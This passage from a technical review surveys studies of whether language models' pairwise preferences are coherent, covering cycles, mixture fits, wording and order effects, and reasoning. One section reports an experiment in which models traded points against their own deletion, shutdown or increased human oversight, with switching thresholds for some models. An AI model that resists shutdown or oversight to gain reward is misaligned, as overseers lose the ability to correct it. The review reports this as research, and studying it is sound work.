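where a and b are the strengths. With α at 0.2, the chooser picks even a vastly better option only 90% of the time.

The table gives the effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
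|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Some components look like moral views. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, one component, with 59% of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, while another, with 26%, favoured roughly the opposite. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, close to the larger human one. On factual questions, the components look more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in the component with the most weight but third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%.

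Extra components always improve the fit to the training data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixture on held-out pairs. They compared its squared error with that of a single Bradley–Terry scale, with and without the random-choice parameter. The mixture matched or beat both versions of the single scale in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

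This is reasonable evidence that one scale is too simple for some models, but weaker evidence that the models have several rankings. Eight of the 28 model fits had only one component even though the answers had failed the test for a single scale, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. OLMo 3 7B had one component on half-lives and one of the largest excesses in the study. Something other than a mixture must have caused those violations.

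Pairwise frequencies alone also can't identify a mixture. A chooser that follows the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half splits every pair 50–50. So does one that alternates between B, C, A and A, C, B, and so does one that flips a coin. The mixture the program reports therefore depends on the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve and the assumptions built into the fit. In trials on simulated data, the program recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and it failed when random choices dominated. Two of the fits above have effective counts of 4.9, close to the cap of five.

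Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a mixture from correlated noise. In the voucher example, the appeal of Athens may rise and fall between answers, so that both Athens trips move above or below Sparta together. A single scale with correlated noise and a mixture of two rankings could both describe this, and would give the same frequencies. No one has yet checked the components against independent evidence such as the models' written reasoning. The fits also pool the answers over wordings and orders, so some components may reflect a particular wording rather than a set of values.

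### A test on moral values

Reading a model's probabilities directly avoids sampling error. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short scenes was worse. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. They took the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token. Six blocks of scenes, from more to less severe, and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of 21 pairs for each model.

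They tested every set against three models of transitive choice:

- The weak utility model requires the majority choices to fit a ranking, which is weak stochastic transitivity.
- The high certainty model requires the model to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.
- The general random utility model requires the probabilities to be a weighted average of rankings. This is broader than the random utility models discussed so far, because it allows any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings.

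| Model | Weak utility (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Mixture of rankings (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

A pass rate of 60% is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of pairwise choices among seven options form a ranking. The 24 failures can't be due to too few samples, because there was no sampling. Fifteen of them involved only one cyclic triple out of 35, and some of those cycles may depend on choices close to 50–50.

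One cycle is hard to explain by chance. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each gave cyclic preferences, in both presentation orders, on the same three scenes: a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy American products. Neither model had any other cyclic triple in that block. Independent random errors would rarely produce a cycle on the same triple all four times.

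The results on mixtures seem to conflict with those of Chawla and colleagues. Every mixture of Bradley–Terry scales is also a mixture of rankings, so no such mixture could exactly fit the 47 sets that failed. But the test is very strict when a model is confident. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, the probabilities around the loop add up to 2.03, and the set fails despite a clear ranking. At least three of the eight sets that passed the high certainty test failed this one. A measure of how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass rate.

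Presentation order accounts for much of the instability. Reversing it changed the ranking or the cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one of Grok's blocks, the violation of physical care moved from worst of the seven to second least bad.

Averaging each model's 12 sets hid this. In Wasson and colleagues' averaged data, four of the five models passed both the weak utility and mixture tests, with similar rankings that put physical care first and loyalty last. But the averaged rankings for DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings from their separate sets. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging sets that pass the mixture test can't produce a fail, while averaging sets that fail can produce a pass. On the weak utility test, averaging can change the result in either direction.

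The models in this experiment answered without reasoning, so their choices might be more consistent if they reasoned first. An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), applied a Bayesian test to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those models generally satisfied transitivity, with violations only in the chat and instruct versions.

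### The case for measurement error

*Voting with the Graph* treats cycles as a symptom of random error. The models it tested judged every pair of four responses to the same question, and the share of questions with a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin flips would produce a cycle for 62.5% of questions.

Random errors in 2% to 3% of answers would be enough to explain these rates. With four options there are six pairs, and a single error creates a cycle only if it falls on one of the three pairs that are not neighbours in the ranking. An error rate of q therefore gives a cycle rate of about 3q. If errors are more common between neighbours, the overall error rate could be higher without producing more cycles. Yagubyan found that 2.8% and 7.9% of answers went against the majority even at temperature 0.

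Noise could explain the cycles, but it may not be the actual cause. *Voting with the Graph* uses a noise model that assumes a true ranking and independent errors. In simulations based on this model, 85% of the arrows that the program removed were errors, compared with about 20% of all arrows. But because the model assumes a true ranking, every cycle in the simulated data comes from errors, so the simulations can't measure how common real cycles are.

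*Voting with the Graph* also reports that a model trained on judgements with the conflicting arrows removed won 52.9% of comparisons on a benchmark, against 51.0% when the program reversed some of those arrows instead. It interprets this as a sign that the conflicting judgements were uncertain rather than firmly mistaken. However, the gap is small, and each figure varies by about a point between runs. The same result would also be expected if the cycles were real, because a real cycle contains no mistaken arrow to reverse. *Voting with the Graph* acknowledges that responses with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, could produce genuine cycles that its method would wrongly filter out.

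Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates error rates without an answer key. Six models compared 100 texts of each of five kinds, with every pair in both orders. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently, then the two answers about a pair are

- both right with probability (1 − ε)²
- in conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε)
- both wrong with probability ε².

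Li scores each text by its wins minus its losses, simulates the scores that different values of ε would produce, and picks the value whose simulated scores best match the observed ones. For GPT-4.1 mini judging short poems, the estimate was 13%. Across the six models, estimates were mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and abstracts, and between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of random or invented words, which have no true ranking to recover.

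The estimate for poems conflicts with Li's own data. With an error rate of 13%, swapping the order should change the winner in 23% of pairs, but it did so in 39%. Using separate error rates for the two positions (15.5% and 10%) still predicts only 22%. A likely reason is that these changes cluster among poems of similar quality, where they barely alter the scores. Brocai and Becker found that pattern directly, and it means that no single error rate describes a model.

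The conflicts also don't look like random errors. Over three runs, 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03% of pairs were in conflict. With 4,950 pairs, independent errors would make this share vary by about 0.7 percentage points from run to run. The much smaller variation suggests that almost the same pairs conflicted each time, as one would expect if order had a repeatable effect at Li's temperature of 0.1.

Zarei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about judges of summaries, whose verdicts flipped depending on the prompt's layout. Among triples whose verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles. Measurement error may therefore explain most cycles in judging tasks, but much of that error is systematic, so asking the same question again will not remove it.

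### Observations that would separate the explanations

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Amos Tversky reported intransitive preferences in 1969. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. Language models are easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can ask the same question a thousand times without the model remembering its earlier answers. The main explanations make different predictions about those repeated answers.

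| Observation | Slips around one ranking | A new ranking drawn for each answer | A fixed rule that creates cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers per pair | Majority cycles disappear | Cycles can remain, with an average probability of at most 67% per choice | Cycles remain and can reach 100% |
| Cycles from one run, tested in a new run | Few recur, mostly among close options | Recur if there are enough answers per pair | Nearly all recur |
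| Several pairs answered in one sample | Slips are unrelated | Answers fit one ranking, which changes between samples | The same cycle appears within a sample |

The test that needs the fewest resources is to look for the same cycles in a new run. An experimenter would list the cycles in one half of the answers and count how many reappear in the other half. With random slips at a uniform rate of 3%, about 3% of the cycles would reappear. The new run should also reverse the order of options, because an order effect would otherwise recur as reliably as a real cycle. The cycle shared by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek passes the test with the order reversed. *Voting with the Graph* publishes cycle rates, but these aren't enough to determine how many of its cycles would pass.

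Asking about several pairs in one sample is the most direct test of the mixture explanation, because it can show whether answers that vary between samples vary together. But the model can see its earlier answers and may adjust later ones to match. The experimenter can reduce this problem by having the model reason about its priorities once, copying that reasoning into separate conversations, and asking about one pair in each. If a mixture is responsible, answers that share the same reasoning should fit a single ranking, and a different sample of reasoning should sometimes give a different ranking.

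## How incoherence changes with the wording of the question

Repeating a question word for word averages out random error, but not the effect of its wording. A model might rank cities one way when asked which it prefers and another way when asked which it would champion. It might also give a clear ranking under one wording and many cycles under another.

### Fifty wordings of one question

An appendix to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* tests how incoherence changes with the wording of the question. The researchers started from "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model write paraphrases in five rounds of ten, showing it the earlier ones to avoid duplicates. They used the same 50 wordings for numbers below 1,000, first names and fictional cities.

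The researchers asked about every pair in both orders with each of the 50 wordings. They used the Eades heuristic to estimate the reversal share for each wording and for a majority vote among the 50.

| Options | Reversal share, single wordings | Reversal share, majority of 50 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.2% to about 33% | 17% |
| Fictional cities | Not stated | 9% |
| Names | 10% to 28%, with one outlier | 7% |

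The outlier is a wording under which the model chose the alphabetically earlier name almost every time. For numbers, the extremes were

- "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?" (0.2%)
- "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" (about a third).

The two least consistent wordings for names, both at about 28%, were "Of the two names, which one would you personally endorse?" and "Please identify your preferred option among these two names." Even the worst wordings did better than the random baseline.

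These figures probably come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's default model, though the appendix doesn't specify it, so they may not apply to newer models. They also come from an older dataset that used names generated by a language model, whereas the paper's main results use common names from the 2020 US census. The reversal share tends to rise with the number of options, which the appendix doesn't give either.

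### A consistent answer to a different question

The share is probably as low as 0.2% because the wording changed the question. People usually put numbers in order of size and names in alphabetical order. In the main experiment, with the "put first" wording, the model overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first alphabetically, or the lower number. A model that sorts the numbers will get a near-perfect coherence score on this question even if it doesn't prefer any number to another.

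In the most coherent wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the number that comes first on a number line, which is presumably the smaller one. Over all 50 wordings, it chose the larger number 70% of the time, so the most coherent wording probably produced roughly the reverse of the ranking that the other wordings lean towards.

Other paraphrases also depart from the original question, such as one that asks which option has "a greater intrinsic value" and another that asks which is "more fitting". Blumer and colleagues don't report checking that the 50 wordings mean the same thing, so the range from 0.2% to a third combines the effect of rephrasing a question with the effect of asking a different one. An experimenter can detect the worst cases by comparing each wording's ranking with obvious orderings, such as by size, by length or alphabetically.

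Order effects may explain much of the other end of the range. By the order-swap formula, an otherwise perfectly consistent model will have a share of 28% if it changes its answer on 56% of pairs when the options swap places. To have a share of one third, it would have to change its answer on 67% of pairs.

The wording of a question affects how strongly a model leans towards the option in one position. Blumer and colleagues found that models seemed to favour the first option when given a command, and may favour the second when asked a question with a phrase inserted in the middle. Wordings that led models to favour the first name also tended to lead them to favour the first city. The finding about commands fits the poor score for "Please identify your preferred option", but the evidence is weak because only three of the 50 wordings are commands. Merging the two orders for each wording before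 computing the share would show how much of the inconsistency remains.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Blumer and colleagues also split the variation in win rates in their main experiment into differences between wordings, differences between pairs, and a remainder they call noise. The table gives the first two as percentages of the total variation, with wording before the slash and pair after it.

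| Model | Numbers | Names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5 / 9.9 | 6.7 / 42.2 | 16.2 / 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.0 / 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6 / 13.4 | 5.0 / 16.4 | 1.3 / 27.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6 / 4.1 | 9.5 / 9.5 | 7.1 / 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5 / 4.6 | 7.2 / 9.3 | Not given |

In 12 of the 14 combinations, win rates varied more between wordings than sampling noise would explain. The two exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash on numbers and Gemini 3 Flash on names. Gemini 3 Flash was also less sensitive to wording than Gemini 2.5 Flash on numbers and cities, which is another reason not to assume that newer models have the same spread of reversal shares.

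The remainder is between 51% and 92% of the total, but not all of it is random. The wording part covers only shifts that apply to all pairs alike. Suppose one wording makes an AI model favour ancient cities and another makes it favour invented ones. This changes the ranking, but a statistical model with separate effects for wordings and pairs puts the change in the remainder. Each question was asked only once per ordered pair and wording, so the data can't separate such shifts from chance. Wording could therefore affect the rankings much more than the table suggests. Asking each question several times under each wording would make it possible to measure these shifts separately from chance.

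### When a majority vote helps

For names, the incoherent share is 7% when the majority answer across wordings is used, lower than the 10% to 28% for single wordings. One would expect this if the mistakes differ between wordings, because the answers under the other wordings then outvote a mistake made under one.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, work out how many wordings a vote needs. Suppose that every pair of n options has a true arrow, and that each wording independently gets it right with probability 1/2 + p. For large n, the majority recovers every arrow once the number of wordings exceeds about

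4 ln n / ln(1/(1 − 4p²)),

and with noticeably fewer wordings it almost certainly contains a cycle. For 200 options, the formula gives about 520 wordings if each answer is right 60% of the time, 120 if it is right 70% of the time, and 47 if it is right 80% of the time.

A majority vote across wordings reduces errors even with too few wordings to remove every cycle. If each of 50 wordings contradicts the true ranking on 40% of pairs, the majority contradicts it on only about 8%.

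However, a model's errors on different paraphrases of a question are unlikely to be independent, and a majority vote keeps the errors that most paraphrases share. For example, Blumer and colleagues vote on each order of the options separately, so a bias towards the first option survives if it appears with most wordings. This may help explain the higher majority share for numbers. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first option 59% of the time with numbers, 52% with names and 51% with cities.

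The proof by Huang and colleagues holds for any set of true arrows, so real cycles remain after the vote, as they do when an experimenter repeats a single wording.

### When a majority vote creates cycles

A vote can also create cycles that no single wording contains. Suppose a model compares the numbers 12, 30 and 47 under three wordings, each of which calls up a different rule:

- smaller numbers first, which gives 12, 30, 47
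- round numbers first, then larger ones, which gives 30, 47, 12
- primes first, then smaller ones, which gives 47, 12, 30.

Each wording has a reversal share of 0%. But two of the three wordings favour 12 over 30, two favour 30 over 47, and two favour 47 over 12, so the majority preferences form a cycle, as they can when a model mixes several rankings. A similar cycle may contribute to the 17% share for numbers, which is far above the share for the most consistent wording. The published shares can't confirm this, since order effects could produce the same result.

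To measure how much the wordings disagree about the ranking, an experimenter can pool their answers in one graph, with an arrow for each answer, and find the gap between the pooled graph's reversal share and the average share for single wordings. If every wording has the same number of answers, the pooled share can't be lower than the average, because no shared ranking can fit a wording better than that wording's own best ranking. In the example, the average is 0%, but the best shared ranking contradicts four of the nine answers, so the pooled share is 44%. If the gap is close to zero, one ranking fits all the wordings about as well as their own best rankings do, and any remaining incoherence comes from within individual wordings.

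### Dropping the most cyclic graphs

Huang and colleagues also propose removing the most cyclic graphs before combining the rest. They wanted to rank 20 language models by their answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each question, and a second check removed any that changed the question's meaning. A judge compared the models' answers under each wording, which gave 50 graphs in each of eight subject categories.

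For each graph, the program counted the cycles of three and four models, ignoring cycles made entirely of ties. It kept the 25 graphs with the fewest cycles in each category and fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to random samples of 20 of them. The table shows how far the resulting rankings were from those of Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means they are reversed.

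| Graphs used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wordings only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| 20 random graphs per category | 0.070 | 0.087 |
| Two least cyclic wordings of each question | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Samples from the 25 least cyclic graphs per category | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The filter brought the average ranking closer to the human one for both judges, but with GPT-5 the choice of wording seems to have contributed little to this gain. Picking the two least cyclic wordings of every question did no better than picking 20 graphs at random. The gain appeared only when the filter could select more graphs from some questions than from others, so it probably came from leaving out questions that separate the models poorly.

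Rewording an MT-Bench question changes both the judge's prompt and the 20 models' answers. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded only the instructions to M-Prometheus-14B. Filtering reduced the distance from 0.066 to 0.057 on coding problems and from 0.043 to 0.031 on mathematics. A single wording of the instructions gave a distance of 0.060 on coding, nearly as low as with filtering.

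Rewording the questions usually produced more short cycles and more ties than sampling new answers to the original questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single wording can make a close contest look decisive, and that paraphrases reveal how close it is. Cycles become rarer only because the filter discards the graphs that contain the most of them. Filtering is reasonable if the goal is a good ranking of the 20 models, but it would make no sense in a measurement of the judge's coherence because it removes evidence of incoherence.

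A stricter filter would keep only graphs with no cycles. Huang and colleagues prove that, if there is a true ranking, this would halve the number of graphs a majority vote needs. But with 20 options and answers that are right 80% of the time, only about one graph in 10<sup>16</sup> would pass.

### Combining several judges

An older approach combines different models instead of different wordings. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), Hu, Zhang and colleagues had three small models compare ten responses to the same question. They added the three preference graphs together, then used the Eades heuristic to remove arrows so that no cycles remained. A version of this work appeared in 2026 as *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*.

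The 2024 paper reported that even GPT-4o, then a leading model, produced at least one cycle in 64% of its graphs for coding problems and 38% for mathematics problems. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, and they sound worse than they are because each graph covers 45 pairs and one wrong answer is usually enough to create a cycle. If each pair has one arrow, random errors in about 3% of answers would be enough to explain the coding figure, and 1.3% the mathematics figure.

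The combined graphs were better at picking out good responses. The responses chosen by each small model alone scored an average of 52.0% to 52.7% across five benchmarks. Adding the graphs together raised this to 54.9%, and removing the cycles raised it to 56.1%. A much larger model, Qwen2-72B, reached 53.1% as a single judge.

Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the combined graphs contained cycles before the removal step, so the experiment doesn't show that combining judges makes cycles rarer. The two combined graphs they print both contain cycles, although removing one arrow from each eliminates them. Even a combined graph without cycles would describe the panel of judges, not the coherence of any one model.

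### What to report

The little evidence there is suggests that no single wording will bring out a model's most coherent preferences on every task. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* gave GPT-4o-mini, an old model, five different system prompts for office tasks such as routing support tickets. Under a prompt of if-then rules, its choices fitted a single ranking in all ten purchasing cases but in only six of ten job applications. Across all five tasks, the share of cases that fitted a single ranking ranged from 80% to 88% depending on the prompt, a difference of only four cases in 50. The prompts also set different policies, such as automating more or escalating more, so they were not paraphrases of one another.

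An experimenter should therefore use several wordings and choose them before seeing the results. From the 50 wordings in *Bouba Beats Kiki*, someone could truthfully report a reversal share for numbers of either 0.2% or 33%. A fair report would include

- the full text of each wording, and how the experimenter checked that they ask the same question
- the reversal share for each wording, or at least the lowest, middle and highest
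- the average of those shares, along with the pooled share
- the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the answer, for each wording
- a matching random baseline for each kind of graph.

An average over more wordings is more precise. If the shares for single wordings have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error is 3.6 points for an average over five wordings and 1.1 points for an average over 50. Two models that differ by 3 points on five wordings may therefore be equally coherent. Comparing the models wording by wording on the same set is more precise, as long as both tend to be more incoherent on the same wordings.

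## How incoherence changes with the method of asking

Some methods of asking cannot produce a cycle. If a model rates each option once from 1 to 5, sorting the ratings always gives a ranking, though possibly with ties. Asking the model to order all the options at once also gives a ranking. Because these methods rule out contradictions that separate pairwise choices allow, a reversal share of 0% from ratings and 10% from pairwise choices does not show that ratings are the better method. To compare two methods, an experimenter also has to check how well the answers from one predict the answers from the other.

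### Free text, forced choice and ratings

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the same tasks differently depending on the reply format. An experiment with both models used 12 tasks as options. Ten came from Anthropic's lists of the tasks Claude Opus 4 liked most and least, such as designing a deep-sea creature and sabotaging nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experiment used the same tasks and the same five wordings of the question in two reply formats. In one, the model answered in free text, and a second model worked out which task it had picked, if any. In the other, a structured output format forced the model to pick one.

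A Bradley–Terry fit gave each task a strength, with "Do nothing" fixed at 0. Each task's strength had the same sign in both formats and for both models. The magnitudes differed substantially between formats, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap. These results measure agreement between formats but do not show which format produced more cycles.

Refusals account for some of the difference. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks. The five harmful tasks form 10 of the 66 pairs. If a model refuses all ten and never picks a harmful task over a harmless one, the fit cannot rank the harmful tasks against each other. Any cycle among them also disappears from the graph, so the free-text answers can look more coherent than the forced choices. Free text also lets the model reason before it chooses, so the experiment changed two things at once.

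The forced format also included choices between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's strength correlated with the sum of its tasks' strengths, but Haiku ranked doing nothing below many single tasks and above sequences of the same tasks. This isn't a cycle, because a sequence is a different option from either of its tasks, and a model may prefer doing one task to doing nothing without also preferring to do two.

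Changing the format sometimes makes little difference. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways to handle emotions. When it gave ratings from 1 to 5 instead, the links between personality and strategy stayed largely the same. For example, more conscientious characters still favoured genuine expression less (rank correlation −0.52). But these results are averages over many scenarios, so they could stay the same even if the answers to individual scenarios changed.

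*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that forced choice changes models' answers, though researchers disagree about the direction. In one check it cites, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time.

### Value ladders

With unrelated options, an experimenter can test only whether the answers fit some ranking. *Incoherent Values?* adds options whose order is known in advance. It builds each "value ladder" by taking an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varying one property across seven levels. In the happiness ladder, level 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, level 4 is the original outcome, in which a human is happy for ten minutes, and level 7 is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

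Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people checked them, and GPT-5.5 then tested whether the order of the levels was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. When the tested models had to choose between two levels of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

The harder test compares each level with a fixed alternative from outside the ladder, such as saving an alligator from death. If a model prefers level 4 to level 3, level 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to level 4, its answers form a cycle. The alligator option is the same in both of its comparisons, so a change in its appeal can't explain why it loses one and wins the other. *Incoherent Values?* found that GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, chose level 4 over the alligator less often than it chose level 3, and level 7 less often than level 6.

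Each of the 100 ladders was compared with 30 fixed alternatives, which gives 3,000 curves per model. Each point on a curve is the share of 20 answers, ten with the options in each order, that favoured the ladder option. A curve passes if this share never falls from one level to the next. An average of 59.5% of curves passed across 16 configurations of models with reasoning on or off.

The pass rate is stricter than a count of cycles. If a model picks level 3 over the alligator 90% of the time and level 4 over the alligator only 80% of the time, the curve fails, but the majority choices still fit the ranking level 4, level 3, alligator. The majority choices form a cycle only if the share drops from above 50% to below it. A single answer out of 20 can also fail a curve. Each curve has six steps, so if steps failed independently, an average pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps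 held.

The test is lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always saves the alligator, whatever the level of happiness, gets a perfect score. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate in the study (80.1% with reasoning) and the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant trend (58.0%). Across the 16 configurations, the pass rate and the share of curves with a trend correlate at −0.54. It would be fairer to compare models only on curves that change.

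With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders on life and species, but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. The study suggests that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so one oddly worded ladder could have a large effect on a topic's average.

### What reasoning and scale change

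*Incoherent Values?* tested six models with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of curves that passed and the share with a significant trend.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
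| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, but it lowered the share of curves with a trend for all six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves. Flattening can't explain all of the improvement for GPT-5.4 Nano. With reasoning on, 23.2% of its curves had no trend, so at least 35.0% of all its curves both passed and had a trend. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% did. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other models.

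The prompt changed along with the reasoning setting. The model was instructed to reply with only "A" or "B" when reasoning was off, and to think the question through before answering when it was on. A fairer test would keep the final answer format the same and vary only the reasoning.

The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat both the smaller Nano and the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results are evidence against the simple rise in coherence with scale that Mazeika and colleagues reported. However, the three GPT-5.4 models may differ in training as well as size. The study's untested conjecture is that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes the small model more coherent.

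The base version of GLM-4.5, which had only its initial training on text, has the lowest score, 10.1%. The study takes this model's choices from log-probabilities instead of sampled answers. If those probabilities went into the curves unrounded, even a fall from 50.2% to 50.1% would have made a curve fail, and hardly any curve would have been flat. The gap between 10.1% and the finished model's 79.5% may therefore overstate the effect of later training.

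### Trade-offs against a rising cost

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also varied intensity, but in a points game. They told models to maximise their points by picking 1, 2 or 3, each worth that number of points. In five categories, picking 3 also brought a penalty for the model itself, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 brought free time instead. Only the intensity changed within a category, and the researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each level.

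If a model weighs points against the cost, it should pick 3 when the cost is low and switch at some level as the cost rises. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated switch came at 4.5 for deletion and 3.0 for shutdown. Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six categories,

- 23 had a statistically significant link between intensity and choice
- 15 of those had a switching point between 0 and 10
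- 5 changed smoothly or at a clear threshold, which the researchers count as coherent
- 26 showed no trade-off.

The last figure is a poor measure of incoherence. In at least seven of the 26 combinations, the model's choice did not vary across the intensities. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved this way in four categories. The prompt had made points the goal, and a model that only maximised points would also make the same choice at every intensity.

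The requirement for a smooth or sudden change is also hard to meet. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices swung by 100 percentage points as capability restrictions grew more severe, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the path was irregular. Sampling noise can make a path irregular. If the true probability of picking 3 falls from 60% to 55% between two levels, 50 answers at each level will show a rise about 27% of the time.

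An irregular path does not prove a cycle either. If a model accepts oversight at level 6 but not at level 5 for the same points, its choices form a cycle only if it also prefers level 5 to level 6. *Incoherent Values?* checked such preferences directly by comparing levels of the same ladder, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues assumed them.

### Position effects and larger menus

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each portfolio was described only by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The researchers scored transitivity after averaging each model's choices over the two orders of each pair. The scores were between 95.7% and 100%, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku's 85.7%, which appears only in the paper's table.

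Averaging removed a strong position effect. When both options were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one letter. Llama 3.1 8B had the most even split, at roughly 58 to 42. When the portfolios differed, the effect depended on how close they were in value. The table shows how often seven open-weight models picked the same position in both orders, and the lowest reversal share this would cause in a graph with one arrow per answer.

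| Type of pair | Same position in both orders | Lowest reversal share |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% | 7% |
| The two are equal on the model's fitted utility | 42% | 21% |

These pairs come from the triples that the researchers used to score transitivity. The same answers can therefore look almost perfectly coherent or seriously inconsistent, depending on whether the experimenter first averages them across orders.

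Changing the prompt's layout had a large effect even after averaging. Ministral 3 8B's transitivity score was 99.4% when the prompt described the portfolios in full sentences and 89.3% when it listed their figures compactly. That difference is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the seven open-weight models under the standard prompt.

Pairwise questions can't show how a choice changes when more options are available. To test this, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two. This should not have affected the odds between the original two, but it did for every model. The researchers' index is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the odds changed. Llama 3.1 8B's average of 0.920 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's average of 0.122 to a factor of about 15. A factor of 15 could turn a 90% preference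 into a 37% one. However, the researchers found that the order of preference stayed fairly stable and that the change mattered mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

The index also penalises models that choose decisively. One extra unit of fitted utility shifts Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 but Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.039. Measured in units of utility, the third portfolio moved Gemma by about 1.8 and Llama by about 4.2, which reverses their order. The conversion is rough because it relies on averages, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the scale.

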